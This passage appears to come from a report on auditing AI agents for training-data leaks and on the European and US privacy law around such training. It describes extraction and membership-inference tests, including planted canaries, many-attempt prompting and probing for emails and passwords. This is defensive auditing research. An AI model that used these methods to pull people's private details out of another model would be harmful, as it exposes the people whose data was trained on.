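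Another reply is to count the vet as one of the people each text belongs to. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes an algorithm for records that involve several people. It selects as many records as possible while limiting how many can involve any one person. With a limit of two, at most two of the 40 texts would remain, and the vet's ε would be 0.2. This is practical for emails, where the sender and recipients are known. In ordinary writing, the developer would first have to work out that "Dad", "the vet" and a surname all refer to the same man, and automatic detectors often miss such references.

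## How can a trained agent be tested for leaks before release?

A developer that filters its data and trains with differential privacy should still test the finished agent, because the filter may have missed something and a programming error can make the privacy guarantee false. Researchers call this test a privacy audit. It has to begin before training, because the most reliable method is to plant invented secrets in the training data and later check whether the agent reveals them.

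### Whose information is at stake, and who could get it?

The auditor first has to decide whose information to protect. This can include contributors and the people they write about, such as a father or manager, who may have more to lose. The choice of whom to protect determines whether the auditor tests single texts or everything that concerns one person.

The auditor also has to decide what access an outsider would have, which determines which tests are realistic.

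| Outsider | What they have | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| User of the finished product | The agent's messages and actions | Extraction with many prompts, realistic tasks |
| Someone who already holds a person's text or recording | The same, plus that material | Membership tests based on answers or movements |
| Anyone who downloads the model | Its parameters and probabilities, perhaps an earlier version | Membership tests based on probabilities |
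| Someone who receives synthetic data written by the model | Only that data | Membership tests on a second model trained on it |

Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that a developer should assume a fairly strong attacker, because the purpose is to measure the worst case. Attackers may also gain more access later if the company publishes the model or someone steals it. Even the weakest position in the table carries some risk. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used one model to write 100,000 synthetic emails and trained a second model on them. They could still reconstruct the endings of some secrets they had planted in the first model's training data.

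### Planting canaries and holding out data

Researchers call a planted secret a canary. Suppose a company is training an agent to fill in booking forms. It could write 6,000 invented bookings, each with a random reference code, and put a randomly chosen half of them in the training data. Because the split is random, any consistent difference in how the agent treats the two halves must come from training.

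Mitchell and colleagues also included 3,000 canaries and held out another 3,000 when they fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the Enron emails. They had a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. The canaries were odd enough for Gemma to memorise but usually still resembled emails. Because they described nobody real, staff could read them freely and repeat them in the data without putting anyone at risk. Repeating a canary helps imitate a contributor who mentions the same fact in many texts.

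Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, so that the audit measures the model people will use. But canaries take the place of useful data. They made up 6.4% of the training set when each was repeated ten times, though the researchers expect that a real product would use fewer.

Canaries cannot represent everything that people write, so the developer should also hold out all texts by some randomly chosen real contributors. Holding out only single texts could make the leak look smaller, because an agent trained on 24 descriptions by one person may also respond to the 25th as familiar.

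### Measuring exposure

An agent may have partly memorised a canary without ever producing it. To detect this, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a measure called exposure. The auditor lists every canary that could have been planted, sorts the list by how probable the trained model finds each one, and looks up the position, or rank, of the one that actually was:

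exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

Researchers planted a canary, the sentence "The random number is 281265017", in a collection of financial news. A canary's exposure is log₂ of the number of possible candidates minus log₂ of the canary's rank among them. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and the trained model ranked the planted one first, so the exposure was about 29.9 bits, the maximum. Had it ranked 1,000th, the exposure would have been about 19.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of candidates an attacker would have to try. A model that has learned nothing about a canary ranks it at random, so about half of such canaries have an exposure below 1.

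A high exposure doesn't mean that the agent will output the number, because even the most probable of a billion candidates can be improbable. Auditors should therefore report exposure and actual recovery separately. To save time, they often rank a canary against a random sample of alternatives, which lowers the maximum possible exposure. With 20,000 candidates, for example, the maximum is 14.3 bits.

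Exposure can help a developer choose between training methods. Carlini and colleagues compared two methods that produced almost equally accurate models. With one, a canary that occurred nine times became extractable, while the model trained with the other memorised far less. They also describe how Google used exposure to limit leaks from Smart Compose, which suggests text as people write emails and was trained on millions of users' messages.

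### Testing the trained agent

To test for membership, Mitchell and colleagues subtract a canary's log-probability before fine-tuning from its log-probability afterward, because an ordinary sentence is probable whether or not the model trained on it. To test for extraction, they give the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and have it write the next ten. Some endings are easy to guess, so they subtract the number of successes on held-out canaries from the number on planted ones.

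One attempt per canary is too few. When Diwan and colleagues gave VaultGemma five attempts at each passage instead of one, the share of passages it completed exactly rose from 7.6% to 9.8%. An attacker can easily make many more than five attempts.

An agent at work does more than complete passages, so the auditor also has to set it realistic tasks, with an empty memory and no files that contain the secrets. For example, the auditor could:

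- ask for a booking form but supply no reference code, and see whether the agent types a planted one
- ask for a script that connects to an online service, and search the code for planted passwords
- ask the agent to email an invented person without giving the address
- show a robot the images from a planted demonstration, and compare its movements with the recorded ones, as in the action-error test

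The auditor should search everything the agent outputs, including web searches, file names and the details it passes to other software. If the agent types a stranger's code into a form and then reports "Your booking is complete", a search of the chat alone will miss the leak.

Experiments suggest that such tests can detect leaks in actions. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models that control a computer from screenshots. Their canaries required the model to type a code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP into a field. When the screenshot did not show the code, median exposure reached its maximum after a canary appeared only four times in training. The membership test in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* also worked on tool-use training tasks, with an AUC of about 0.7.

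### Estimating ε from an audit

Differential privacy limits how well any membership test can do, so a successful test gives a minimum value for ε. Rearranging the earlier bound gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor plants 500 canaries and holds out 500, and a test flags 250 of the planted ones and 5 of the others. The true-positive rate is 50% and the false-positive rate is 1%, so with a negligible δ the estimate of ε is ln(0.50 / 0.01) ≈ 3.9. Because some of that may be luck, auditors usually calculate confidence intervals for the error rates and use their cautious ends, as *UniAud* (2025) describes. Here the true-positive rate could be as low as 45.5% and the false-positive rate as high as 2.3%, so the auditor can claim only that ε is at least about 3.0. If the developer had promised ε = 2, something would be wrong with its software or its calculations.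 The result would be consistent with a promise of ε = 8 but would not confirm it.

In practice the estimates tend to be far below the guarantee. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a guarantee of ε = 4 and planted half of 1,000 canaries in the training data. Their best lower bound on ε was about 1. The bound depended heavily on the canaries. Its average over four set-ups was 0.09 when the secret was a random token, 0.54 when it was a rare pair of tokens, and 0.97 when it was a new token added to the model's vocabulary for the audit. Without differential privacy, the same change of canary raised the true-positive rate on a small Qwen model from 4.2% to 49.6%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

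These canaries measure something close to the worst case rather than the typical risk, because no contributor's secret consists of a token that exists nowhere else. But Panda and colleagues also found that a weak test can miss a leak entirely. When the model saw each canary only about once, the lower bound on ε was 0. The audit's design also limits how high the estimate can go. They made 100 guesses about which canaries were in the training data, and even if every guess had been correct, the bound would have been only 2.99 at 99% confidence, including for a model with a true ε of 20.

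Better canaries bring the estimate closer to the truth. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), canaries designed by an optimisation algorithm gave lower bounds several times higher than earlier canaries did on image classifiers, although the gain was less consistent under an older method of calculating the bound. An auditor can avoid training hundreds of models by putting many canaries into one training run, but similar canaries affect the model in similar ways, which makes it harder to tell which were included. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) raised the estimates by choosing canaries that interfere less with each other, again on image classifiers.

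The training method can also affect whether an audit works. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that audits mostly gave meaningful estimates when all of a model's parameters were fine-tuned, but not always with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Panda and colleagues found little difference between the two. A developer that uses LoRA should therefore check that its audit can detect a leak at all, for instance by repeating some canaries many times.

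### Canaries that behave unlike real secrets

The OpenAI study found that the same secret can look safe or badly exposed depending on how the training example presents it. In one experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues taught a 20-billion-parameter model to sort customers' questions to a bank. Each canary had a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. They trained one version of the model with the code also visible in the customer's message and another with it blacked out there. They then hid the code from both models and measured exposure.

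When the code had been visible in training, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, which is close to the score of a model that had learned nothing. When the code had been hidden, exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 by 16 appearances. The model trained with the code visible had learned to copy it from the message, and when the researchers put a different code there, the model always copied the new one.

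Contributors' demonstrations probably include both details copied from the screen and details typed from memory. A contributor who copies a phone number from an email into a calendar teaches the agent to copy. But if a contributor types their father's number from memory, the agent can predict it only by memorising it. An audit that planted only codes visible on the screen could miss leaks of memorised details. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another.

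When canaries appear in training also affects the test result. In the banking experiment, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 if they came in the first fifth of training and 13.3 if they came in the last fifth. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, was constant in that case. When it shrank towards the end, as it does in many training runs, the median exposure was 8.8 for the early canaries and 1.3 for the late ones. An auditor who adds canaries near the end of such a run could therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

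The other canaries in the data can also change the result. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, but 13.3 when the data also included canaries repeated more often. This is the opposite of the interference that Dagréou and colleagues describe, perhaps because the models and measures differ. A developer therefore can't assume that one real secret among ordinary data would behave like a canary planted with hundreds of others.

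### Unfair comparisons and missed matches

An audit can also indicate a leak where none exists if the training and held-out examples differ in date, as in some membership tests on pretraining data. The same can happen when they differ in topic, for instance if the training demonstrations came from nurses and the held-out ones from programmers.

Random selection before training prevents this. For agents already trained without it, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, estimate from the text alone how likely each example is to be a training example, and discount the test's success accordingly. The correction needs some overlap between the groups. If every training text is old and every comparison text is new, the test can measure little after the correction.

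Barbero and colleagues warned about the opposite error, searching only for matching strings. Some canaries should therefore be facts in ordinary words, such as "Ines Rowe, the island's only vet, takes insulin". A person or a second model can then check whether the agent reveals the fact in any wording, though numbers still need exact matching.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent tasks and sees no leaks. If the agent leaks in a share p of such tasks, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the leak rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 1,000 leaks. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need to run about three million tasks without a leak.

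The trials also have to be independent. Running each of 30 tasks 100 times gives 3,000 results, but they reveal little about how the agent would handle a 31st. And the calculation covers only uses like those tested, whereas an attacker will look for the prompts most likely to cause a leak. Exposure and membership tests help because they can detect partial memorisation before the agent has leaked anything.

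### What developers publish and what outsiders can check

Several of Google's model reports include memorisation tests. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the report on the 2023 language model PaLM 2 measured how often the model reproduced canaries planted in its training data, while the reports on Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 tested for memorisation of passages sampled from the training data. Panda and colleagues object that the canaries in such reports were random tokens, and their experiments suggest that random tokens understate the risk. The report on Gemini 2.5 counted near copies, using a string similarity threshold of 0.9. Barbero and colleagues point out that this threshold would have excluded OLMo 2's near copy of an arithmetic question.

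Google's finding that VaultGemma reproduced none of about a million passages has a similar weakness. Diwan and colleagues argue that a uniform random sample consists mostly of passages that occur only once, which models rarely memorise. They also sent VaultGemma 200 simple prompts, such as "Email address of Sarah is", and two replies contained details they could match to a real person. Without the training data, they could not tell whether the model had memorised those details.

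All of these tests measure text that a model writes, so they do not show how often an agent built on the model would enter someone's details in a form. A figure such as "0% memorised" is also hard to interpret unless the report gives the number of attempts, the rule for counting a match, and how often and when each canary appeared in training.

Outsiders can run some audits if a model is open. Rossi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, use random strings that already occur in training data, such as cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format, which provides a fair comparison group without retraining the model. The auditor still has to know which strings were in the training data, and results for random strings may not apply to personal information such as a medical diagnosis.

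An auditor can test a closed service by posing as a customer. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes opening accounts, uploading realistic documents that contain a special marker, asking questions about them, and consistently giving good ratings to a particular kind of answer. If a later model gives that kind of answer whenever the marker appears, the provider probably trained on the feedback. This could expose a company that broke a promise not to train on customers' files, but it wouldn't show whether the model reveals the files' contents.

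### Which results should stop a release?

A developer should stop a release if the agent reveals a real person's private detail or a working password that was not in its context and that the developer can trace to the training data. One case is enough, because other people may be able to repeat it and the search has probably missed other secrets. The developer should also stop the release if canaries planted in the training data appear in ordinary tasks more often than canaries held out of it. If a lower bound on ε exceeds the promised value, the release should stop until the developer finds the error.

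Other results are a reason to postpone collecting more data, even if the current agent seems safe. If the agent memorises canaries that appeared only once, asking contributors not to repeat themselves will not protect them. If a test can reliably identify who contributed to a project for people with a rare disease, the developer should change its method before recruiting anyone else.

Most thresholds are harder to justify. An exposure of 10 bits leaves an attacker with about a million candidates for a nine-digit number, but only about ten for a four-digit PIN, so no single limit suits both. A leak rate of one in 100,000 might be tolerable for business addresses but unacceptable for diagnoses. Developers should set these limits before they see the results, when they have less reason to choose limits that the agent already meets. Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage necessary but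 often insufficient, and also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD.

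## What do data protection law and regulators require?

Many duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, begin before any recording starts. The regulation applies to developers based in the EU, and to many elsewhere that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Suppose a company training an office agent uses a labelling firm to hire 5,000 people in Europe, who record tasks on their own computers and describe each step. One contributor's recording includes a reminder to call Marta Lind about Dad's insulin. The father and Marta Lind don't know the recording exists, but they have rights over it, as does the contributor.

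### Who is responsible?

Under the GDPR, a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The company is the controller here because it chooses what people record and what the agent should learn. The labelling firm is a processor, which may handle the recordings only on the company's instructions and under a written contract. If the firm keeps copies to sell to another customer, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

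Responsibility is harder to establish when several parties handle the data. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B, a public dataset of web images, and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website was responsible, because the curators did not host the images. A company that commissioned recordings and keeps them on its own servers could hardly make the same argument.

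### Finding a lawful basis

A controller needs one of six lawful bases for using personal data, and three are realistic here. The company could ask contributors for consent, but they can withdraw it at any time, and regulators doubt that employees can consent freely when refusing might harm their careers. A contract can justify using data that the work requires, such as bank details for paying people. The father has no contract with the company and nobody asked for his consent, so neither basis covers his data.

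Private companies often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for using scraped training data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains the test in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The company must pursue a legitimate interest and need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

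The EDPB adopted this version of the guidelines in July 2026 for public consultation, so the final wording may differ. The guidelines cover personal data that private organisations scrape from outside sources, or pay someone else to scrape, to train generative AI. They don't cover text that a developer commissions from contributors. But the same three conditions apply to any controller that relies on legitimate interests, so much of the reasoning also applies to commissioned text.

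Whether the company needs real personal data is partly an empirical question. Feizi and colleagues found that invented tasks were enough to teach models where to click, so a company with the same goal would struggle to show that it needs anyone's real calendar. Tang and colleagues got better results from real recordings than from synthetic ones, so a company that wants to predict when people will turn to an AI assistant would have a stronger case for using real data.

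Even if the company needs real recordings, it has to weigh its interests against those of the people in them. Contributors expect the company to use their recordings, but the father has no reason to expect that his prescription will help train an agent. For scraped data, the EDPB suggests measures that can change the outcome of this weighing, such as excluding some kinds of data from the start, deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible, and limiting memorisation.

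### Telling contributors and third parties

When a company collects data directly from someone, it must tell them at that point who it is, why it wants the data, what its lawful basis is, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights they have. "We use your recordings to improve our services" would be too vague if the company plans to publish the parameters of an agent trained on them.

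The company must normally also inform people whose data it gets from someone else within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To notify the father, the company would have to work out who he is and find his address, which would mean collecting more data about him. It could reasonably publish a notice instead, though he is unlikely to see it. The exception is less convincing for a colleague whose email address appears in 40 recordings, because the company could email them.

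Contributors can help by asking other people before recording, or by closing their messages. But the company cannot pass its own duty to contributors by adding a line to their contract.

### Sticking to the purpose and collecting less

A controller must collect personal data for a specific purpose and may not later use them for an incompatible one. In a project with Handshake AI, OpenAI asked for work files to compare AI systems with professionals. If a company collected European contributors' files for that purpose and later wanted to train on them, it would have to consider how closely the two purposes are related, what people expected, how sensitive the files are and what harm could follow. It might need new consent. The same rule would prevent an employer from collecting screen recordings to train AI and then quietly using them to judge who works slowly.

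Data minimisation is a legal duty as well as a technical precaution. For scraping, the EDPB recommends that developers consider synthetic data first, define precisely what they will collect, and exclude websites that regularly contain certain kinds of data. It also recommends that they filter the data after collection and, where feasible, replace, anonymise or pseudonymise what remains. A company that gives contributors instructions has more control over its data than a scraper does. It can tell them to use an invented contact list, so it would find it harder to justify recording a real one.

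The company also may not keep data for longer than it needs to. This can conflict with auditing, because auditors often need the original text. The company could compromise by deleting most of the originals, keeping a small sample under strict access controls until the audit is complete, and using invented canaries for the rest.

### Health and other special categories

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, and to genetic data and some biometric data. To use such data, a controller needs both a lawful basis and a specific exception. Contributors can explicitly consent to the use of information about their own operations, but they cannot consent on behalf of another competent adult, such as the father.

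Under EU law, personal data can count as sensitive even if it only hints at a sensitive fact. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner counted as processing sensitive data, because it could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a recording of someone teaching a robot to cook without pork might be sensitive data, because it could reveal their religion. Automatic detectors that look for words such as "diabetes" would not flag that recording.

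Large collections will almost inevitably contain some unrequested sensitive details. The EDPB thinks an earlier ruling about search engines, *GC and Others*, may help developers who scrape such data incidentally. In that case, the Court applied the prohibition on processing sensitive data only within the limits of the search engine's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The EDPB says developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting or spreading such data, and regulators would judge each case separately. A company that commissions recordings would probably find it harder to use this reasoning, because it has more power to keep sensitive details out.

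### The impact assessment

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Large-scale use of health data always requires one. Recording thousands of people's screens would almost certainly require one too, because it combines close monitoring with new technology and may involve employees. The tile experiment probably would not have needed one, because it only asked a few hundred participants to describe coloured squares.

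The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to reduce them. For language-grounded training, the developer should state which training method it will use, because imitating a contributor's text creates a different risk from learning from a rating. The developer should also plan the canaries and decide in advance which test results would stop the release. If the remaining risk is high, the developer must consult the regulator before processing begins.

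An assessment written after training cannot serve this purpose, because by then the company can no longer choose which contributors to hold out and the recordings have already influenced the agent.

### Objecting and asking for erasure

People can object when a company processes their data on the basis of legitimate interests. The company must then stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons that override the person's interests. If the company relies on consent instead, people can withdraw that consent, although this doesn't make earlier training unlawful. They can also ask the company to erase their data on several grounds, including a successful objection. The company normally has one month to respond.

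Erasing a recording from the dataset is easy if the company has kept a separate list that links codes to people. Finding every mention of the father in other people's recordings is much harder. If the agent has already been trained, the company may also need to retrain it or apply unlearning, though unlearning may only hide the information. The company could avoid some disputes over erasure by giving contributors a few weeks to withdraw before training starts.

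Third parties rarely benefit from these rights because they have to know about the data before they can object. Hong and colleagues similarly criticise opt-out tools for web datasets for leaving people to find and remove their own information.

### When does a trained model count as anonymous?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a developer has a strong reason to argue that its finished agent is anonymous. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB when a model counts as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that training on personal data doesn't automatically produce anonymous parameters, and told regulators to examine each model separately.

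Under the opinion, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all the means reasonably likely to be used by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* notes that this covers both deliberate attacks, such as membership inference, and accidental leaks to ordinary users.

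The opinion lists several kinds of evidence. The right-hand column gives examples of what the company with the office agent could provide.

| What regulators examine | What the company could provide |
|---|---|
| Choice and preparation of data | The rules for excluding material, and the number of identifiers that reviewers found in a random sample after filtering |
| Training method | The values of ε and δ if it used differential privacy, and whether they apply to a text or a person |
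| Measures that affect outputs | The agent's results on realistic tasks, with and without an output filter |
| Resistance to attacks | Extraction tests, and membership tests at a low false-positive rate |
| Documentation | The impact assessment, advice from its data protection officer, and the attackers it considered |

The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", so a company could collect all of this and still not know whether it had met that standard. Suppose tests show that an agent leaks a personal detail in at most one in a million tasks. If people give it ten million tasks a day, it could leak up to ten details in that time. The robots that Peng and colleagues tested might fail the standard because of membership inference alone, although a developer could argue that few outsiders would have the original recordings.

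Under the opinion, a model cannot count as anonymous if it is designed to provide information about people in its training data, such as a model that imitates a particular person's voice. A household robot that learns its owner's habits may be in a similar position, since it is supposed to retain information about its owner.

Under the opinion, a company that deploys another developer's model should also assess for itself whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch describes the resulting duties to investigate and keep records as demanding. But if the model really is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, and the unlawful training does not make that use unlawful. Regulators could still punish the original violation, and they can order a company to delete a dataset or even a model.

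A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists sensitive data, compatible purposes and impact assessments among the subjects the EDPB left out of the opinion. All three matter for commissioned recordings.

### What the Irish and UK regulators have done

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has unusual influence because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) reviews five years of supervising AI. Much of this work happens before a product launches, when companies voluntarily show the regulator their plans and it recommends changes. The number of such engagements about AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2025, partly because of generative AI.

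This approach can keep personal data out of training, whereas a fine imposed years later cannot change a model that people have already downloaded. But the discussions are mostly private, so contributors may never learn what a company originally planned.

The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) covers agents that can read people's email and direct messages. In it, the Data Protection Commission said that several companies had planned to train models on data their agents extracted from private messages. The regulator told the companies that such training does not comply with the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. Several companies also made commitments about sensitive data such as health information, but those discussions are continuing.

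The regulator was particularly concerned about people who write to someone who uses an agent, without knowing that the agent might read their messages. A friend whose message appears in a contributor's screen recording is in the same position. The statement does not deal with commissioned recordings, but a company that collects them should expect the same objection if the recordings show private messages. The statement is not a court judgment and does not name the companies, but the regulator has said it will check that they keep their promises.

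The UK has its own version of the GDPR. By October 2026, ten companies had made or promised changes to data protection after pressure from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026). The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Their commitments include clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards.

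The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants developers to identify a lawful basis, explain what they do, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The last should matter most for leaks from training, because it calls for evidence that a filter or training method works. The ICO also cited growing evidence that people can extract training data, including passwords and keys to online services. It is monitoring developers' progress.

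The ICO asked developers and other experts to explain by 20 November how they manage the privacy risks of agents, and will use the answers in future guidance. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. One new article would explicitly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop and run AI. Another change would have narrowed the definition of personal data.

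In April 2026, EU member states opposed the AI article, although the EU's data protection authorities had supported it on the condition that the law added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced a common position that restored the article in a revised form and kept the existing definition of personal data (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

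None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, before negotiating with the Council. Agreement may be difficult. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the opposing camps in October as far apart.

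Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains what the Council's text would change for AI developers:

- **Legitimate interests.** Developers could rely on them without asking for consent. Safeguards and the right to object would apply whichever lawful basis they chose.
- **Sensitive data.** These could be in training data only incidentally, as a remainder that the developer did not set out to collect. A developer that found any would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.
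- **Pseudonymised data.** These would not count as personal data for a recipient that could not identify the people behind them. Processors would remain covered by the GDPR.

Supporters of the Digital Omnibus want to reduce costs and uncertainty. They promise savings of €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that anyone who trains on huge datasets will pick up sensitive data by accident, so a strict reading of the current law could make such training permanently unlawful. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, criticises the Council for retreating from simplification of the GDPR.

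The privacy group noyb considers the AI article a huge gift to large technology companies. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the law would simply assume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for old chats and for people who have never used the company's products. It regards the added safeguards as empty because the GDPR already requires them.

Cornelißen instead reads the new article as keeping the balancing test, because it refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which includes that test. Many companies already rely on this provision. On this reading, the company with the office agent would still have to consider the father's interests. The practical effect would depend on whether regulators and courts continued to apply the test strictly or treated the new article as a sign that AI training should normally pass.

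Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, makes a broader objection in a paper from October 2026. *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a summary by Lawgent, the law firm that commissioned the paper, reports that Korff thinks the GDPR already strictly limits automated decisions by AI. He criticises exceptions in the EU's AI Act that weaken the rules on sensitive data and purpose limitation. He welcomes the decision to drop the new definition of personal data, but warns that attempts to revive it continue. He argues that reviving it would violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

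According to Cornelißen, the provision on pseudonymised data would bring back part of what the European Commission wanted from that definition. It also resembles a 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that the same pseudonymised data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. Suppose the labelling firm gives the company recordings with random codes and keeps the list of names. The company might then argue that the recordings are not personal data in its hands. But Desai and colleagues found that language models can sometimes name an author from the text alone, so withholding the list does not prove that the company cannot identify anyone.

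Contributors could also find it harder to learn what a company holds about them, because the Council's position would make it easier to refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive. A European Trade Union Institute study, described by Turki (2026) on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, concludes that the European Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and crowdworkers who suspect that a company trained on their rejected work might want to use them too.

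### Rules in the United States

American law depends much more on the state, the type of data and what the company promised. California's privacy law gives residents the right to see and delete their personal information, and has fully covered employees and contractors since 2023. It applies only to businesses that exceed a certain size or handle a lot of personal information, so it would not cover a university study like the tile experiment.

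An amendment that took effect in 2025 clarifies that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. This makes it harder for a company to argue that a person's rights end once their text has become model parameters. But the law doesn't specify how a company should delete one person's information from a model.

Many state privacy laws exempt publicly available information. Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to rethink this exemption, because scraping combines scattered pages into training data, a use people never expected. The exemption probably matters less for private recordings and chats, although these can also contain public information.

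The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has forced companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos. In 2022 the agency reached a similar settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent.

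These orders punished companies for deception or unlawful collection, and did not give each user a right to have a model deleted. They also concerned fairly specialised systems. If only a few recordings were at issue, a regulator might hesitate to order the deletion of a large language model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Do model parameters contain personal data?

The least settled question is whether a model's parameters, or weights, are personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that merely storing a language model does not involve processing personal data, because parameters represent general relationships between pieces of words and do not store information about individuals as a database does. On this view, the GDPR would still cover the training data and any personal data the agent outputs, but contributors could not demand changes to the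 model. Under the EDPB's opinion, published five months later, the answer depends on what personal data people can get out of the model.

Hamburg's argument has some merit. Nobody can point to the parameters that store Marta Lind's phone number, because the agent also uses the same parameters for many other sentences. The agent may also guess a correct answer, as with many email addresses. But a compressed file still contains the original text, even though people can't read it directly. DeepSeek produced real Enron addresses but none of the invented ones, so the real ones almost certainly came from its parameters.

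The DeepSeek experiment also suggests that one answer for the whole model may be too crude, because researchers could retrieve some people's addresses but not others'. One contributor who asks for erasure might therefore have a strong claim while another has none, but neither could usually find out where they stand without the developer's help.

If a model's parameters contain personal data, a developer that publishes them is disclosing that data, and everyone who downloads the model may become responsible for it. If they don't, a company could delete the recordings and keep using what the agent learned from them, subject only to rules about the agent's outputs.

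Whether a model counts as anonymous may change after its release, since later training can bring memorised details back, as it did with DeepSeek. A developer could reasonably conclude that its agent was anonymous, and another company's harmless-looking fine-tuning could then make someone's details extractable. The second company might then be responsible for personal data that it never collected and did not know the model contained.
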